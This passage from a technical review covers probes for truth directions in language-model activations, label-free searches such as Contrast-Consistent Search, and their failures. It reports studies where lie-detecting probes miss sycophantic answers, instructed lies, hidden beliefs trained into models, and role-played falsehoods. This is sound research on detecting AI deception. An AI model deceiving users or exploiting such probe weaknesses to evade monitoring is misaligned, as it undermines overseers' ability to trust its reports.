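where μ is the average activation for that topic and polarity. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-dependent direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

For affirmative statements, the vector from the average to the true statements is t_G + t_P. A probe trained only on affirmatives will roughly follow this sum. For negated statements, the corresponding vector is t_G − t_P. Projecting the second onto the first gives the probe's reading for a true negated statement:

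(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The sign of the probe's reading for a true negated statement depends on which direction is longer. Suppose t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). The probe's weights are their sum, (1, 2), which gives 5 for a true affirmative statement but −3 for a true negated one. If t_P shrinks to (0, 1), the reading for the negated statement is 0, so the probe can't tell true negations from false ones. If t_P shrinks to (0, 0.5), the reading is 0.75 and the probe works for both affirmative and negated statements.

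Training on both affirmative and negated statements makes it possible to estimate t_G separately. Bürger and colleagues did this, leaving out one topic at a time. Along t_G, true and false statements separated with an AUROC close to 1 for both polarities. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found a similar plane in models from the Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Mistral families. *Social Priors* (2026) used the same method on Qwen3-32B and found a general direction that perfectly separated true from false statements within each polarity.

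The existence of t_G is weaker evidence for a single truth signal than it may seem, because in this model t_G is just the average of the affirmative and negated truth vectors. Suppose a network had two unrelated, perpendicular truth signals of equal strength, one for affirmative sentences and one for negated sentences. Their average would still give a positive reading for true sentences of both kinds, and the equation would fit the activations perfectly.

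Results on sentences not used to fit the directions are more convincing. The general direction also separated true from false among statements joined by "and" or "or" and among statements in German. Adding these sentences to the analysis did not reveal a third direction of comparable importance. After averaging within each set to remove other variation, the first two directions accounted for over 60% of the variation related to truth.

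Some information about truth lies outside the plane, however. After Bürger and colleagues removed the plane from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. This probe failed on other topics, which suggests that each topic also has its own features that vary with truth. When its training also included compound sentences, the probe transferred partly to compound sentences on other topics. Bürger and colleagues therefore conclude only that the truth-related space has at least two dimensions. Vicidomini also found that a single direction loses information. In a small model, one direction computed without fitting a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.938, while a linear probe on the full activations reached 0.989.

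### Why the plane may be a stage of processing

Among sentences about cities, the product τp in the equation is 1 for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. It is −1 for "Paris is in Italy" and "Paris is not in Italy". So t_P tracks whether the city is in the country named, regardless of whether the sentence contains "not". Marks and Tegmark had suggested a feature of this kind, which they called "close association". The circuit in the small transformer also computes this, since it compares a stated attribute with a recalled one and has no way to handle "not".

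To work out whether the sentence is true, a model has to combine this match with the sentence's polarity, because a match makes an affirmative sentence true and a negated one false. Like the product of two signs in the earlier example, the result isn't a weighted sum of the two inputs, so the model needs a non-linear step. One would expect the match to appear in earlier layers than truth.

Poulis and colleagues found this order in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe at every layer on affirmative statements about cities and tested it on the negated versions. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements. On negated statements, though, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means they nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked well on both.

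They also measured the share of truth-related variation that each of Bürger's directions explained. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one, whose share had begun to fall. In Bürger's equation, the variation a direction explains is proportional to its squared length. The projection formula therefore predicts reversed readings at layer 7, readings near zero at layer 12 and correct ones later, which roughly matches the probe results.

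Bürger and colleagues had examined layer 12 because true and false statements differed most there, but the two directions also happened to be equally strong at that layer. Poulis and colleagues therefore interpret the plane as one stage of a transition in the model's processing, not as the permanent form in which models represent truth. Marks and Tegmark had seen signs of the same transition in LLaMA-2-13B, where the vectors for cities and negated cities pointed in opposite directions in early layers, were perpendicular in later ones and finally aligned.

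This account is plausible, but it rests on measurements of what each layer contains. To show that the model computes truth from the match, researchers would have to change the match signal in an early layer and check that the general direction changes accordingly in a later layer.

Layer depth also doesn't easily explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results. They read activations from roughly the last eight of LLaMA-30B's 60 layers, where a general direction should already dominate, yet their probes still got most negated facts wrong. The cause could be their older model, their more varied facts, or their non-linear probes, which may have picked up incidental patterns.

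### Arithmetic and counting

The best layer also depends on the task. Poulis and colleagues found almost perfect separation in early to middle layers for single facts about cities and for two such facts joined by "and". For equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", the AUROC was only about 0.65 at layer 12 and peaked much later. This may be because a model has to calculate the answer before it can compare it with the one in the equation, and other research places that calculation in the middle to late layers.

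Once the signal for arithmetic appeared, it overlapped with the signal for facts. At layer 25, a probe trained only on one-operation equations classified the statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. Like Marks and Tegmark's results on number comparisons, this suggests that quite different tasks can share a direction.

The shared direction did not extend to tasks with several steps. Probes trained on one-operation equations did much worse on equations with two operations, and even worse on equations with three. Training on two-operation equations did not improve results on three-operation ones, where the AUROC stayed below 0.65.

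Probes failed on counting in a similar way. They were nearly perfect on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", but with only two cities, a model can check whether both are in France instead of counting. Most of the drop in performance came with a third city, and a fourth and fifth made little further difference. On lists of five, a probe trained on lists of two scored 0.57, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained some of the information, but in a direction that training on the simpler task did not find.

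The pattern held in all four models that Poulis and colleagues tested, though none had more than nine billion parameters. Larger models may evaluate these claims more reliably, and the signal might be clearer in them. The results still show that a probe can't be trusted on a harder task just because it works on an easier one about the same facts.

### General and specific directions

The evidence so far is mixed. Some probes transfer between very different subjects, while others fail on a slightly harder version of the same task. Ying and colleagues argue that these findings are compatible because a model has many truth directions, some of which work in nearly all domains, some in several and some in only one. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis.

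Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for each of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics). Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four, but did poorly on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In this test, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked them again with a note from a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. This label is debatable, because a model that defers to an expert may have changed its estimate of the right answer.

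A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them, including sycophancy. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist even where probes trained on a single domain fail to find them. But a direction can work in every domain without corresponding to a single feature, and Ying and colleagues raise the possibility that their general directions are combinations of domain-specific ones. For example, if three domains had perpendicular truth directions, the sum of those directions would give positive readings for true statements in each domain.

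They also separated general truth directions from domain-specific ones. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first five directions, all perpendicular to each other, each classified statements well across the domains. The directions they found afterwards in single domains were accurate there but close to chance elsewhere. A model can thus have several general truth directions, and different training procedures may find different ones.

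Ying and colleagues found that the cosine of the angle between two probes only moderately predicted whether one would work on the other's domain, with an R² of 0.56 (1 would be a perfect prediction). A cosine weighted towards directions in which the test activations vary reached 0.98. This weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data, so the close fit is not very surprising. But it shows that two probes can point in very different directions and still agree on nearly every statement, because most of their difference lies in directions along which the activations hardly vary. The near-right angles that Poulis and colleagues measured between prompts are therefore not enough to show that the probes detect different things; their transfer tests are better evidence.

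Steering with these directions had small effects. Ying and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions, each paired with the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type. They added a direction at layer 15 and measured how this changed the correct answer's log-probability minus the wrong answer's. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. Where the model had initially favoured the wrong answer, steering changed almost nothing.

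Marks and Tegmark found much larger effects, but they changed the activations of a statement that the model was about to label true or false, whereas Ying and colleagues tried to influence which fact the model would recall. A direction may encode the result of checking a statement without having any role in recalling facts. It could then satisfy Harding's condition of use when the model labels statements but not when it recalls facts.

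### What training as an assistant changes

After learning to predict text, most models go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and behave as helpful assistants. Ying and colleagues compared Llama models before and after this stage. Before post-training, probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter models. Afterwards, the AUROC was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller. Post-training had apparently moved the signal for sycophantic answers away from the other truth directions. Burns's argument for why a truth signal would form is about learning to predict text, so it gives no reason to expect the signal to keep its form through post-training.

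Post-training also makes true answers coincide with obedient ones, because assistants learn to give answers that are both. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They asked Llama 3.3 70B questions such as "What is 7+6?", told it to put the answer in square brackets, and then supplied either the right answer in round brackets or a wrong answer in square ones. A probe trained on statements about cities and Spanish translations, along with their negations, scored an AUROC of 0.07, and a version adapted to chat format scored 0.105. Both probes almost always ranked the wrong answer that followed the instruction above the right answer that broke it.

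Marks and Tegmark had trained on these kinds of statements, as had Bürger and colleagues. Bürger also took part in the new study. Including negations had stopped one feature from coinciding with truth in the training data, but another still did. von Klinski and colleagues separated that one from truth too, by adding questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. The resulting probe scored 1.0 on the brackets test.

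The new probe also did well on a more realistic test. The experimenters told the models to play characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected the answers. A probe can succeed on such data just by detecting the instruction to play a character. To prevent this, the experimenters placed both the character's false answer and the ordinary assistant's true answer after the same instruction. The older probes scored 0.61 and 0.89, and the new one scored 0.98. Bürger and colleagues had earlier reported that their classifier distinguished lies from truthful replies with 94% accuracy in role-playing scenarios, but their test lacked this safeguard. The prompts that led to lies usually mentioned a reason to lie, which the classifier might have detected instead.

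Each such repair requires someone to think of the confusing feature first. On Gemma 4 31B, one older probe was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known confusions but scored only 0.17 on the characters, so the low score must have come from something those tests did not cover. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) reports a similar gap. Probes detected lies better in more capable models when the prompt told the model to lie, but their performance dropped sharply on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

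The wording around a statement also affects the probe directions. Poulis and colleagues found that adding the question "Is the following correct?" left the directions close to those for bare statements unless the prompt also ended with "Answer". When the prompt ended with "Answer" but only instructed the model to read the sentence, the directions shifted, but transfer from arithmetic to facts did not improve. Better transfer seems to require both a request to judge the statement and a position at which to give the judgement.

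### What a conversation changes

Lampinen and colleagues guarded against the same confusion before they found that readings can reverse during a conversation. They trained their probes on general questions, with Gemma 3 27B as their main model. In a first test, they told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers. The readings for new questions reversed, which suggests that the probe had been tracking which answer was appropriate. They therefore added opposite-day examples, labelled by the real facts, to the training data and obtained a direction that remained correct in both settings.

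Despite this precaution, by the end of each of the two replayed conversations the probe still scored wrong answers above right ones, but only for questions on that conversation's topic. One conversation was about consciousness. In the other, the AI went from discussing the power of chakras (centres of spiritual energy in some traditions) to describing itself as a god. The reversal appeared in most of the layers where the probe worked, so reading from another layer would not have avoided it.

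The model's own answers changed in much the same way. Its accuracy fell only from 99% to 95% on general questions, but from 78% to zero on questions about chakras. In this case, the probe offered no advantage over reading the answers.

Several variations suggest that the role the model plays causes the readings to reverse. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. The readings barely moved after a story, clearly presented as fiction, about a civilisation inside the sun. A final exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras moved the readings partway back. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and the correct answers to questions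 about a model's consciousness are open to dispute, more so than the answers to questions about chakras.

Von Klinski and colleagues used a similar remedy, training their probe on examples where the instructions call for wrong answers, and the probe still worked. But they set up each character with one instruction followed by one question, and they name longer conversations as an open problem. Nobody has yet tested their probe on conversations like those Lampinen and colleagues replayed.

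### What a search without labels has to cope with

The two-dimensional model has a direct consequence for contrast pairs. Suppose each pair consists of an affirmative statement and its negation. If the first has truth value τ, the second has −τ and the opposite polarity, so their activations are

a₁ = μ₁ + τ t_G + τ t_P

a₂ = μ₂ − τ t_G + τ t_P.

The difference between a statement and its negation is (μ₁ − μ₂) + 2τ t_G. The polarity-dependent direction cancels because both statements mention the same city and country. If both statements in a pair are affirmative, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy", the difference contains 2τ(t_G + t_P). A search on such pairs may find a direction that fails on negated sentences, even with no noise in the data. Pairs with negations leave the constant term μ₁ − μ₂, which the search has to remove because it reflects the presence of "not" rather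 than truth.

The choice of layer still matters with negated pairs. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, t_G is weak, so little remains after the subtraction. The useful layers for arithmetic come even later. A researcher without labels can't try every layer and keep the best, so they need another way to choose or have to rely on the layer that worked for questions with known answers.

The same problem arises with tasks and contexts. Ying and colleagues could recover a direction for sycophantic answers by adding labelled examples of them, and von Klinski and colleagues corrected their probe with labelled examples in which truth and obedience conflict. A label-free search has no such examples. It can run directly on activations from the new task, in the context where accuracy needs to be read, but it then has to find the right direction among all the others in those activations.

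The truth direction is harder to find without labels when it accounts for less of the variation among activations, and its share varies widely between tasks. Poulis and colleagues found that, at layer 25, it accounted for 17% of the variation for simple statements about cities, 1% for equations with one operation, and 0.5% for equations with three. For both kinds of equation, a single direction unrelated to the labels accounted for about 30%. A search that looked only for the largest difference between activations would probably find the truth direction for the city statements but miss it for the equations.

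## Finding the direction without labels

Contrast pairs make it easier to find truth among larger sources of variation, because the two copies of a question share almost everything except the answer. A researcher can compare the copies to remove most of the unrelated variation before the search begins.

### An example with three coordinates

Suppose each activation has only three coordinates. The first is 1 if the question and its answer together make a true statement, and −1 if they make a false one. The second is 2 if the answer is "Yes" and −2 if it is "No". The third is 4 if the topic is geography and −2 if it is animals.

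| Question | With "Yes" | With "No" | "Yes", centred | "No", centred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | (1, 2, 4) | (−1, −2, 4) | (1, 0, 3) | (−1, 0, 3) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Is Paris in Italy? | (−1, 2, 4) | (1, −2, 4) | (−1, 0, 3) | (1, 0, 3) | (−2, 0, 0) |
| Are cats mammals? | (1, 2, −2) | (−1, −2, −2) | (1, 0, −3) | (−1, 0, −3) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Are cats reptiles? | (−1, 2, −2) | (1, −2, −2) | (−1, 0, −3) | (1, 0, −3) | (−2, 0, 0) |

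In the original activations, topic accounts for a variance of 9, the answer word for 4 and truth for 1. Truth therefore makes up about 7% of the total, and the activations vary most along the topic direction.

Burns and colleagues first remove the effect of the answer word from the activations. They average the activations that end in "Yes", which gives (0, 2, 1) here, and subtract this average from each of them. They do the same for "No", where the average is (0, −2, 1). This centring sets the second coordinate to zero everywhere. The topic remains, but it is the same in both copies of a question, so subtracting the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation cancels it.

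The four differences lie on a single line, the truth axis, with questions whose right answer is "Yes" at one end and questions whose right answer is "No" at the other. Projecting centred activations onto this line separates true statements from false ones. The procedure uses no labels, but it also doesn't identify which end is the true one.

### What survives the subtraction

The subtraction can reveal a truth signal only if the network has already computed one. Suppose a network merely added a vector q for the question to a vector for the answer word, as Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformer without normalisation does. The two activations would be q + a(Yes) and q + a(No), and their difference would be a(Yes) − a(No) for every question. Centring removes this constant, so nothing would be left.

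Anything that remains must therefore depend on the combination of question and answer. Truth does, because "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others.

In a model that reads from left to right, the two copies have identical activations until the answer word appears. By then the model may already have computed which answer is likely and only have to check whether the word matches. The difference between the copies could then carry much the same information as the model's own answer, so it is important to compare any label-free method with simply asking the model.

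Whether the answer agrees with an opinion stated in the question depends, like truth, on both the question and the answer, so it would also survive the subtraction.

### The two terms of the CCS loss

Contrast-Consistent Search trains a linear probe of the usual form, p = σ(θ·h + b), on the centred activations. Let p⁺ be its output for the copy that ends in "Yes" and p⁻ its output for the copy that ends in "No". The loss for one question is

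(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second, the confidence loss, is zero when the probe gives at least one answer a probability of zero. Each term alone has a useless solution, as some example values show.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
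| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

A probe that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly consistent, and one that always outputs 0 is perfectly confident, but only a probe that gives the two copies opposite and extreme values makes both terms of the loss small. The last row shows the lowest loss a probe can reach if it always outputs the same number.

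Burns and colleagues minimise the average loss over all questions by gradient descent, starting from ten random directions and keeping the run that ends with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", and check whether the result is above 0.5.

### The direction of greatest variation

A simpler method takes the differences between the centred copies and finds their top principal component, the direction along which they vary most. It uses no logical rule. It gives one answer to questions whose differences fall on one side of zero along this direction, and the other answer to the rest. In the three-coordinate example, the differences vary only along the truth axis, so the top component is that axis.

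The two methods are more alike than they look. For a direction θ, let a be the projection of the "Yes" copy and b the projection of the "No" copy. Since the activations are centred, the variance of the differences along θ is

average(a²) + average(b²) − 2 · average(ab).

The first two terms are large when the projections are far from zero, which is roughly when the confidence loss is low. The last term contributes most when a and b have opposite signs, which is roughly when the consistency loss is low. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, credit this breakdown to Nora Belrose and colleagues.

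### What the search found in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested both methods on ten datasets, including film and product reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They rewrote each dataset as questions with two possible answers, using about nine prompts per dataset. For comparison, they asked the models directly and adjusted the threshold so that half the predictions fell on each side, an adjustment they call calibration.

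| Model | Calibrated prompting | CCS | Top principal component | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* left a sixth model, T0, out of the average because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. On T0, calibrated prompting reached 90.5% accuracy and CCS only 77.6%.

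These results showed for the first time that a search without labels could compete with asking the model. But CCS closed only about a quarter of the gap between calibrated prompting and the labelled probe, and much of its lead came from T5, without which the average lead would have been under two points. CCS was less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated prompting.

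The models' training also differed in ways that matter for the argument from text prediction. UnifiedQA's developers had trained it to answer questions, and Burns and colleagues had trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa on labelled examples of whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-J had learned only to predict the next token. CCS reached 61.7% accuracy on GPT-J, better than the 56.0% from prompting but far below what a probe trained with labels could achieve on the same activations.

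Burns and colleagues checked whether CCS was just learning quirks of each dataset by training it on one dataset and testing it on the others. Training on Amazon product reviews gave an average accuracy of 71.8% across the datasets, slightly higher than training on each dataset separately. The datasets often used different answer words, such as "Positive" and "Negative" in one and "Yes" and "No" in another. A single probe trained on all ten datasets did about as well as ten separate ones, with an accuracy of 71.5%.

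This is good evidence for a shared direction, with two reservations. Burns and colleagues centred each test dataset separately, so the method had access to that dataset's unlabelled examples. They also scored each test set using the better of the direction's two orientations, so a direction that ran from false to true in one dataset and from true to false in another would still have counted as a successful transfer.

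CCS sometimes did well when trained on a single unlabelled pair, although this varied greatly between datasets. Burns and colleagues tested it with 1, 2, 4 or more pairs, drawing 32 samples of each size. The three-coordinate example shows how one pair can be enough, since any one of its four differences gives the whole line. But one pair can't supply the group averages, because each group's average would be its only activation, and subtracting it would leave zero. The averages probably came from a larger set, so the method probably used more unlabelled data than the number of pairs suggests. For this test, Burns and colleagues also used whichever prompt gave the highest accuracy when they asked the model directly, and identifying that prompt requires labels.

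### Misleading prompts and uninformative outputs

Burns and colleagues tried to make the models' own answers worse by putting absurd answers before each question, including that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. With this prefix, UnifiedQA's accuracy under calibrated prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

UnifiedQA was the only model that the prefix affected much, and GPT-J's prompted answers became slightly more accurate. Burns and colleagues added a more serious caveat in a footnote. They had found similar behaviour when the answers in the prefix were correct, so the drop in UnifiedQA's accuracy may have come from the strangeness of the text rather than from imitation of its errors. UnifiedQA's token probabilities partly fit that explanation. When the prefix came before film reviews, the words "positive" and "negative" lost probability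 to irrelevant tokens, many of them numbers. Burns and colleagues took this as some evidence of imitation, because several answers in the prefix contain numbers, but giving more probability to numbers isn't the same as giving false answers.

The result also depended on which activations CCS used. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer. CCS was robust in the encoder, but in the decoder its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as prompting's did. This may be because activations close to the output reflect the output's errors.

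Burns and colleagues also ran a test that avoided the doubt about imitation. They used a version of DeBERTa that had only learned to fill in masked words, and placed the label in the middle of the prompt, so the output at the final token should reveal little about it. On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy from the activations, compared with 71.6% from the model's outputs. However, the test covered only one dataset, and judging whether a review is positive is among the easiest tasks for a language model.

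### Pairs or logic

The top principal component came within 1.1 points of CCS, and a method that looked for two clusters among the differences reached 70.2%. Both methods used the same pairs and centring as CCS but no explicit logical rule. Most of CCS's accuracy in the 2022 experiments therefore came from the contrast pairs, and its loss function added little.

Even a random probe can classify the pairs well. In the three-coordinate example, the arbitrary direction (0.2, −0.7, 0.7) projects the four differences to 0.4, −0.4, 0.4 and −0.4. It classifies every question correctly once someone chooses which sign means true, because the differences vary only with truth. Real activations are noisier, but linear probes with random weights and no training average about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets.

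This figure depends on choosing the better orientation for each probe. Reversing a probe that is right 75% of the time gives one that is right 25% of the time, so without that choice random probes would average 50%. An accuracy of 50% is therefore too low a baseline for CCS. Canavan and colleagues included random probes when they tested label-free methods in 2026.

Training does help. A single CCS probe reaches about 92% accuracy across the datasets that UnifiedQA handles well. Removing that probe's direction from the activations and searching again gives another probe that reaches about 91%, and repeating this yields 20 perpendicular directions with only slightly decreasing accuracy. Removing one other direction, the average true activation minus the average false one, brings both CCS and labelled probes down to about 50%, so the 20 directions are not separate truth signals. Each apparently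 overlaps with the true-minus-false direction without capturing all of it.

The probes also satisfy the logical rule less well than the training loss suggests. On new questions, their CCS loss is sometimes above 0.20, which is worse than giving every answer a probability of 0.4. They often rate both answers to a question as true, or both as false. The combined answer can still be right, because the probe tends to be more confident when right than when wrong. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the search has found a feature that satisfies the rules of negation.

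### What the confidence term does

Schouten and Bloem tested each term of the loss separately, using Llama-2-7B and five datasets on which CCS works well. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term.

The confidence term seems to do more than prevent the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input, which is the usual explanation for it. A linear probe without a constant can reach that solution either by shrinking its weights to zero or by pointing in a direction along which the training activations don't vary. When Schouten and Bloem blocked both routes, accuracy without the confidence term hardly improved.

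A direction can easily be consistent without distinguishing anything. If the activations vary very little along it, every projection is close to zero and every probability is close to 0.5, so the two probabilities in each pair always add up to about one. The confidence term requires large projections, and for weights of a fixed length this means choosing a direction along which the activations vary a lot. On film reviews, probes trained with only the confidence term had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the top principal component of the activations.

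CCS therefore favours whichever feature varies most, whether or not it distinguishes the two copies. This helps when truth is salient, as it usually is in well-made contrast pairs, but hurts when another feature varies more.

### Contrast as an eigenvalue problem

Schouten and Bloem argue that one should search for contrast relative to the overall variation. For each question, the product ab of the two copies' projections is negative if they fall on opposite sides of zero and positive if they fall on the same side. In the three-coordinate example, the average product is lowest along the truth axis, at −1, compared with 0 along the answer-word axis and 9 along the topic axis.

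Finding the direction with the most negative average product doesn't require gradient descent. If the rows of the matrices X⁺ and X⁻ are the centred activations of the two copies, the solution is an eigenvector of

M = (X⁺)ᵀX⁻ + (X⁻)ᵀX⁺.

An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In the example, the eigenvalues are −8 for truth, 0 for the answer word and 72 for topic. Computing the eigenvectors gives the same result every time, whereas CCS can reach different solutions depending on its random start.

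Unlike the principal-component method, this one keeps only the term −2 · average(ab) and drops the two terms that only reward variation. This difference affects the accuracies that Schouten and Bloem measured in Llama-2-7B. The range for CCS covers 30 random starts. SNLI and RTE test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and COPA tests whether it can pick the more likely cause or effect of an event.

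| Dataset | Token read | CCS | Top principal component | Eigenvalue method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | Answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Number comparisons | Full stop | 92% | 56% | 93% |
| Cities | Full stop | 98–99% | 51% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | Full stop | 92–93% | 53% | 93% |
| SNLI | Answer | 49–90% | 77% | 82% |
| COPA | Answer | 51–68% | 54% | 53% |
| RTE | Answer | 46–61% | 49% | 50% |

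At the answer word, the principal component did about as well as CCS on the easy datasets, which matches the results from 2022. At the full stop, it was near chance on three datasets where CCS was close to perfect. The truth signal was still there, but it was the second component for cities and reviews and the fourth for number comparisons. So the logical rule does matter in some settings, and the claim that CCS's accuracy comes almost entirely from the contrast pairs holds best at the answer word. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry et al., 2023) also replaced the CCS loss, using one based on the midpoint of each pair and the displacement between its members. For one setting, the resulting probe had very similar weights to CCS.

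The eigenvalues also provide a check that needs no labels. If the two copies differ in only one feature, one eigenvalue should stand out from the rest. Schouten and Bloem found this pattern for Amazon reviews. For SNLI, where CCS was unreliable, the eigenvalues were spread out, which suggests that the pairs differed in several ways.

COPA had two prominent eigenvalues. To find out what the first one's direction represented, Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme readings. In one, a host served dinner to guests, and the two possible effects were that the guests went hungry or that they were gracious. The first direction separated unpleasant outcomes from pleasant ones. The second predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs.

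Schouten and Bloem could tell from the eigenvalues that COPA's pairs contain more than one contrast, but to find out which one was truth, they had to read the examples and compare the predictions with the labels. Even if only one eigenvalue were prominent, the corresponding feature could be something other than truth.

### The size of the search space

A search through thousands of coordinates can also find a convincing pattern where there is none. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, study this problem in simulated data rather than language models. Projection pursuit is a technique for finding directions along which data don't follow a bell curve. They measure this with excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve. Its minimum is −2, reached when half the points sit at one value and half at another, as they would along an ideal truth direction.

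Grozavescu and Girolami prove that noise alone can reach this minimum. With an even number n of data points and at least n − 1 coordinates of pure noise, some direction made entirely of noise divides the points into two perfect groups. A labelled probe can fit random labels for the same reason, and the problem can affect CCS too. Each dataset in the 2022 experiments had at most 600 training questions. With one prompt and activations of 4,096 numbers, a probe could therefore divide the questions in a great many arbitrary ways and still give confident, opposite values to the two copies of each question. This would explain why probes can have low training loss but high loss on new questions.

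If a smaller space is known to contain the signal, however, the search can be restricted to it. Grozavescu and Girolami show that this removes the false patterns without excluding the right direction, provided that the signal has negative excess kurtosis. In their main bound, the number of data points that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions searched, so narrowing the search from 4,096 dimensions to 16 would lower that number by a factor of about 256. Checking the result on separate data can't replace this restriction, because a check can reveal a bad direction but can't find a good one that the search missed.

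If the smaller space is unknown, it can be estimated from the directions of greatest variation. Whether this works depends on the amount of data. With 1,024 dimensions and 4,096 points, a search within the known space could find a signal of strength 0.92, while the estimate from variation needed a strength of 2.20. With 32 dimensions and 262,144 points, the search within the known space needed 0.49 and the estimate needed only 0.22. The point where the two methods perform equally well also moved by a factor of up to a hundred when another direction varied more than the signal.

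Contrast pairs also narrow the search. The activations still have thousands of coordinates, but most of the variation cancels, so a method that favours high variation is less likely to pick a meaningless direction. CCS may therefore do worse than the labelled probe partly because it fails to find the right direction, even though the activations contain the information. One could narrow the space further by keeping only directions that separate true from false on questions with known answers. But the harder task may use a direction outside that space, as Poulis and colleagues found with their counting claims.

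### What the researcher still supplies

CCS uses no labels in its loss, but it relies on several choices that bring in outside information. Someone has to write the questions so that exactly one of two answers is right, and someone has to choose the prompts. Burns and colleagues used 8 to 13 prompts per dataset.

The search also assumes, less obviously, that "Yes" and "No" are right about equally often. Suppose "Yes" is right for nine questions out of ten in the three-coordinate example. The "Yes" copies then have an average truth coordinate of 0.8 and the "No" copies an average of −0.8. After centring, the difference between the copies is only 0.4 for the nine common questions, but −3.6 for the rare one. A little noise is enough to push many of the common questions to the wrong side. If "Yes" is always right, centring reduces every difference along the truth axis to zero, which removes the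 signal the search needs.

Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which requires labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* repeated some of their experiments with unbalanced data. On film reviews, accuracy dropped considerably when one answer was right in at least 80% of cases. On RTE, this happened at about 90%.

The effect of unbalanced training data isn't entirely predictable. Canavan and colleagues trained probes to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. As expected, both CCS and the principal component got much worse when all the training solutions were correct. When all of them were incorrect, both methods did at least as well as on balanced data, although centring should have done the same damage. When the task was to detect rare malicious computer commands, no label-free method scored an AUROC above 0.75 if at least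 99% of the training examples were safe. This matters because rare failures are an obvious thing to look for without labels, and data in which failures are rare is unbalanced by definition.

Researchers must also choose which layer to read. Burns and colleagues mostly read the last layer, although the middle layers worked better for T5 and UnifiedQA. In GPT-J, adding a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer lowers the accuracy of CCS much more at the last layer than eight layers earlier. The last layer mainly predicts the next token, which may have little to do with the answer after such a phrase. Canavan and colleagues used mathematics problems with known solutions to choose the layer where CCS performed best.

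### Which end is true

Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every probability p into 1 − p. When p⁺ and p⁻ add up to one, this swaps them and leaves the loss unchanged. A search based on negation alone can therefore sort statements into two groups, but it needs one more bit of information to identify the true group. The principal component and the eigenvalue method have the same limitation, because reversing a direction changes neither the variance along it nor its eigenvalue.

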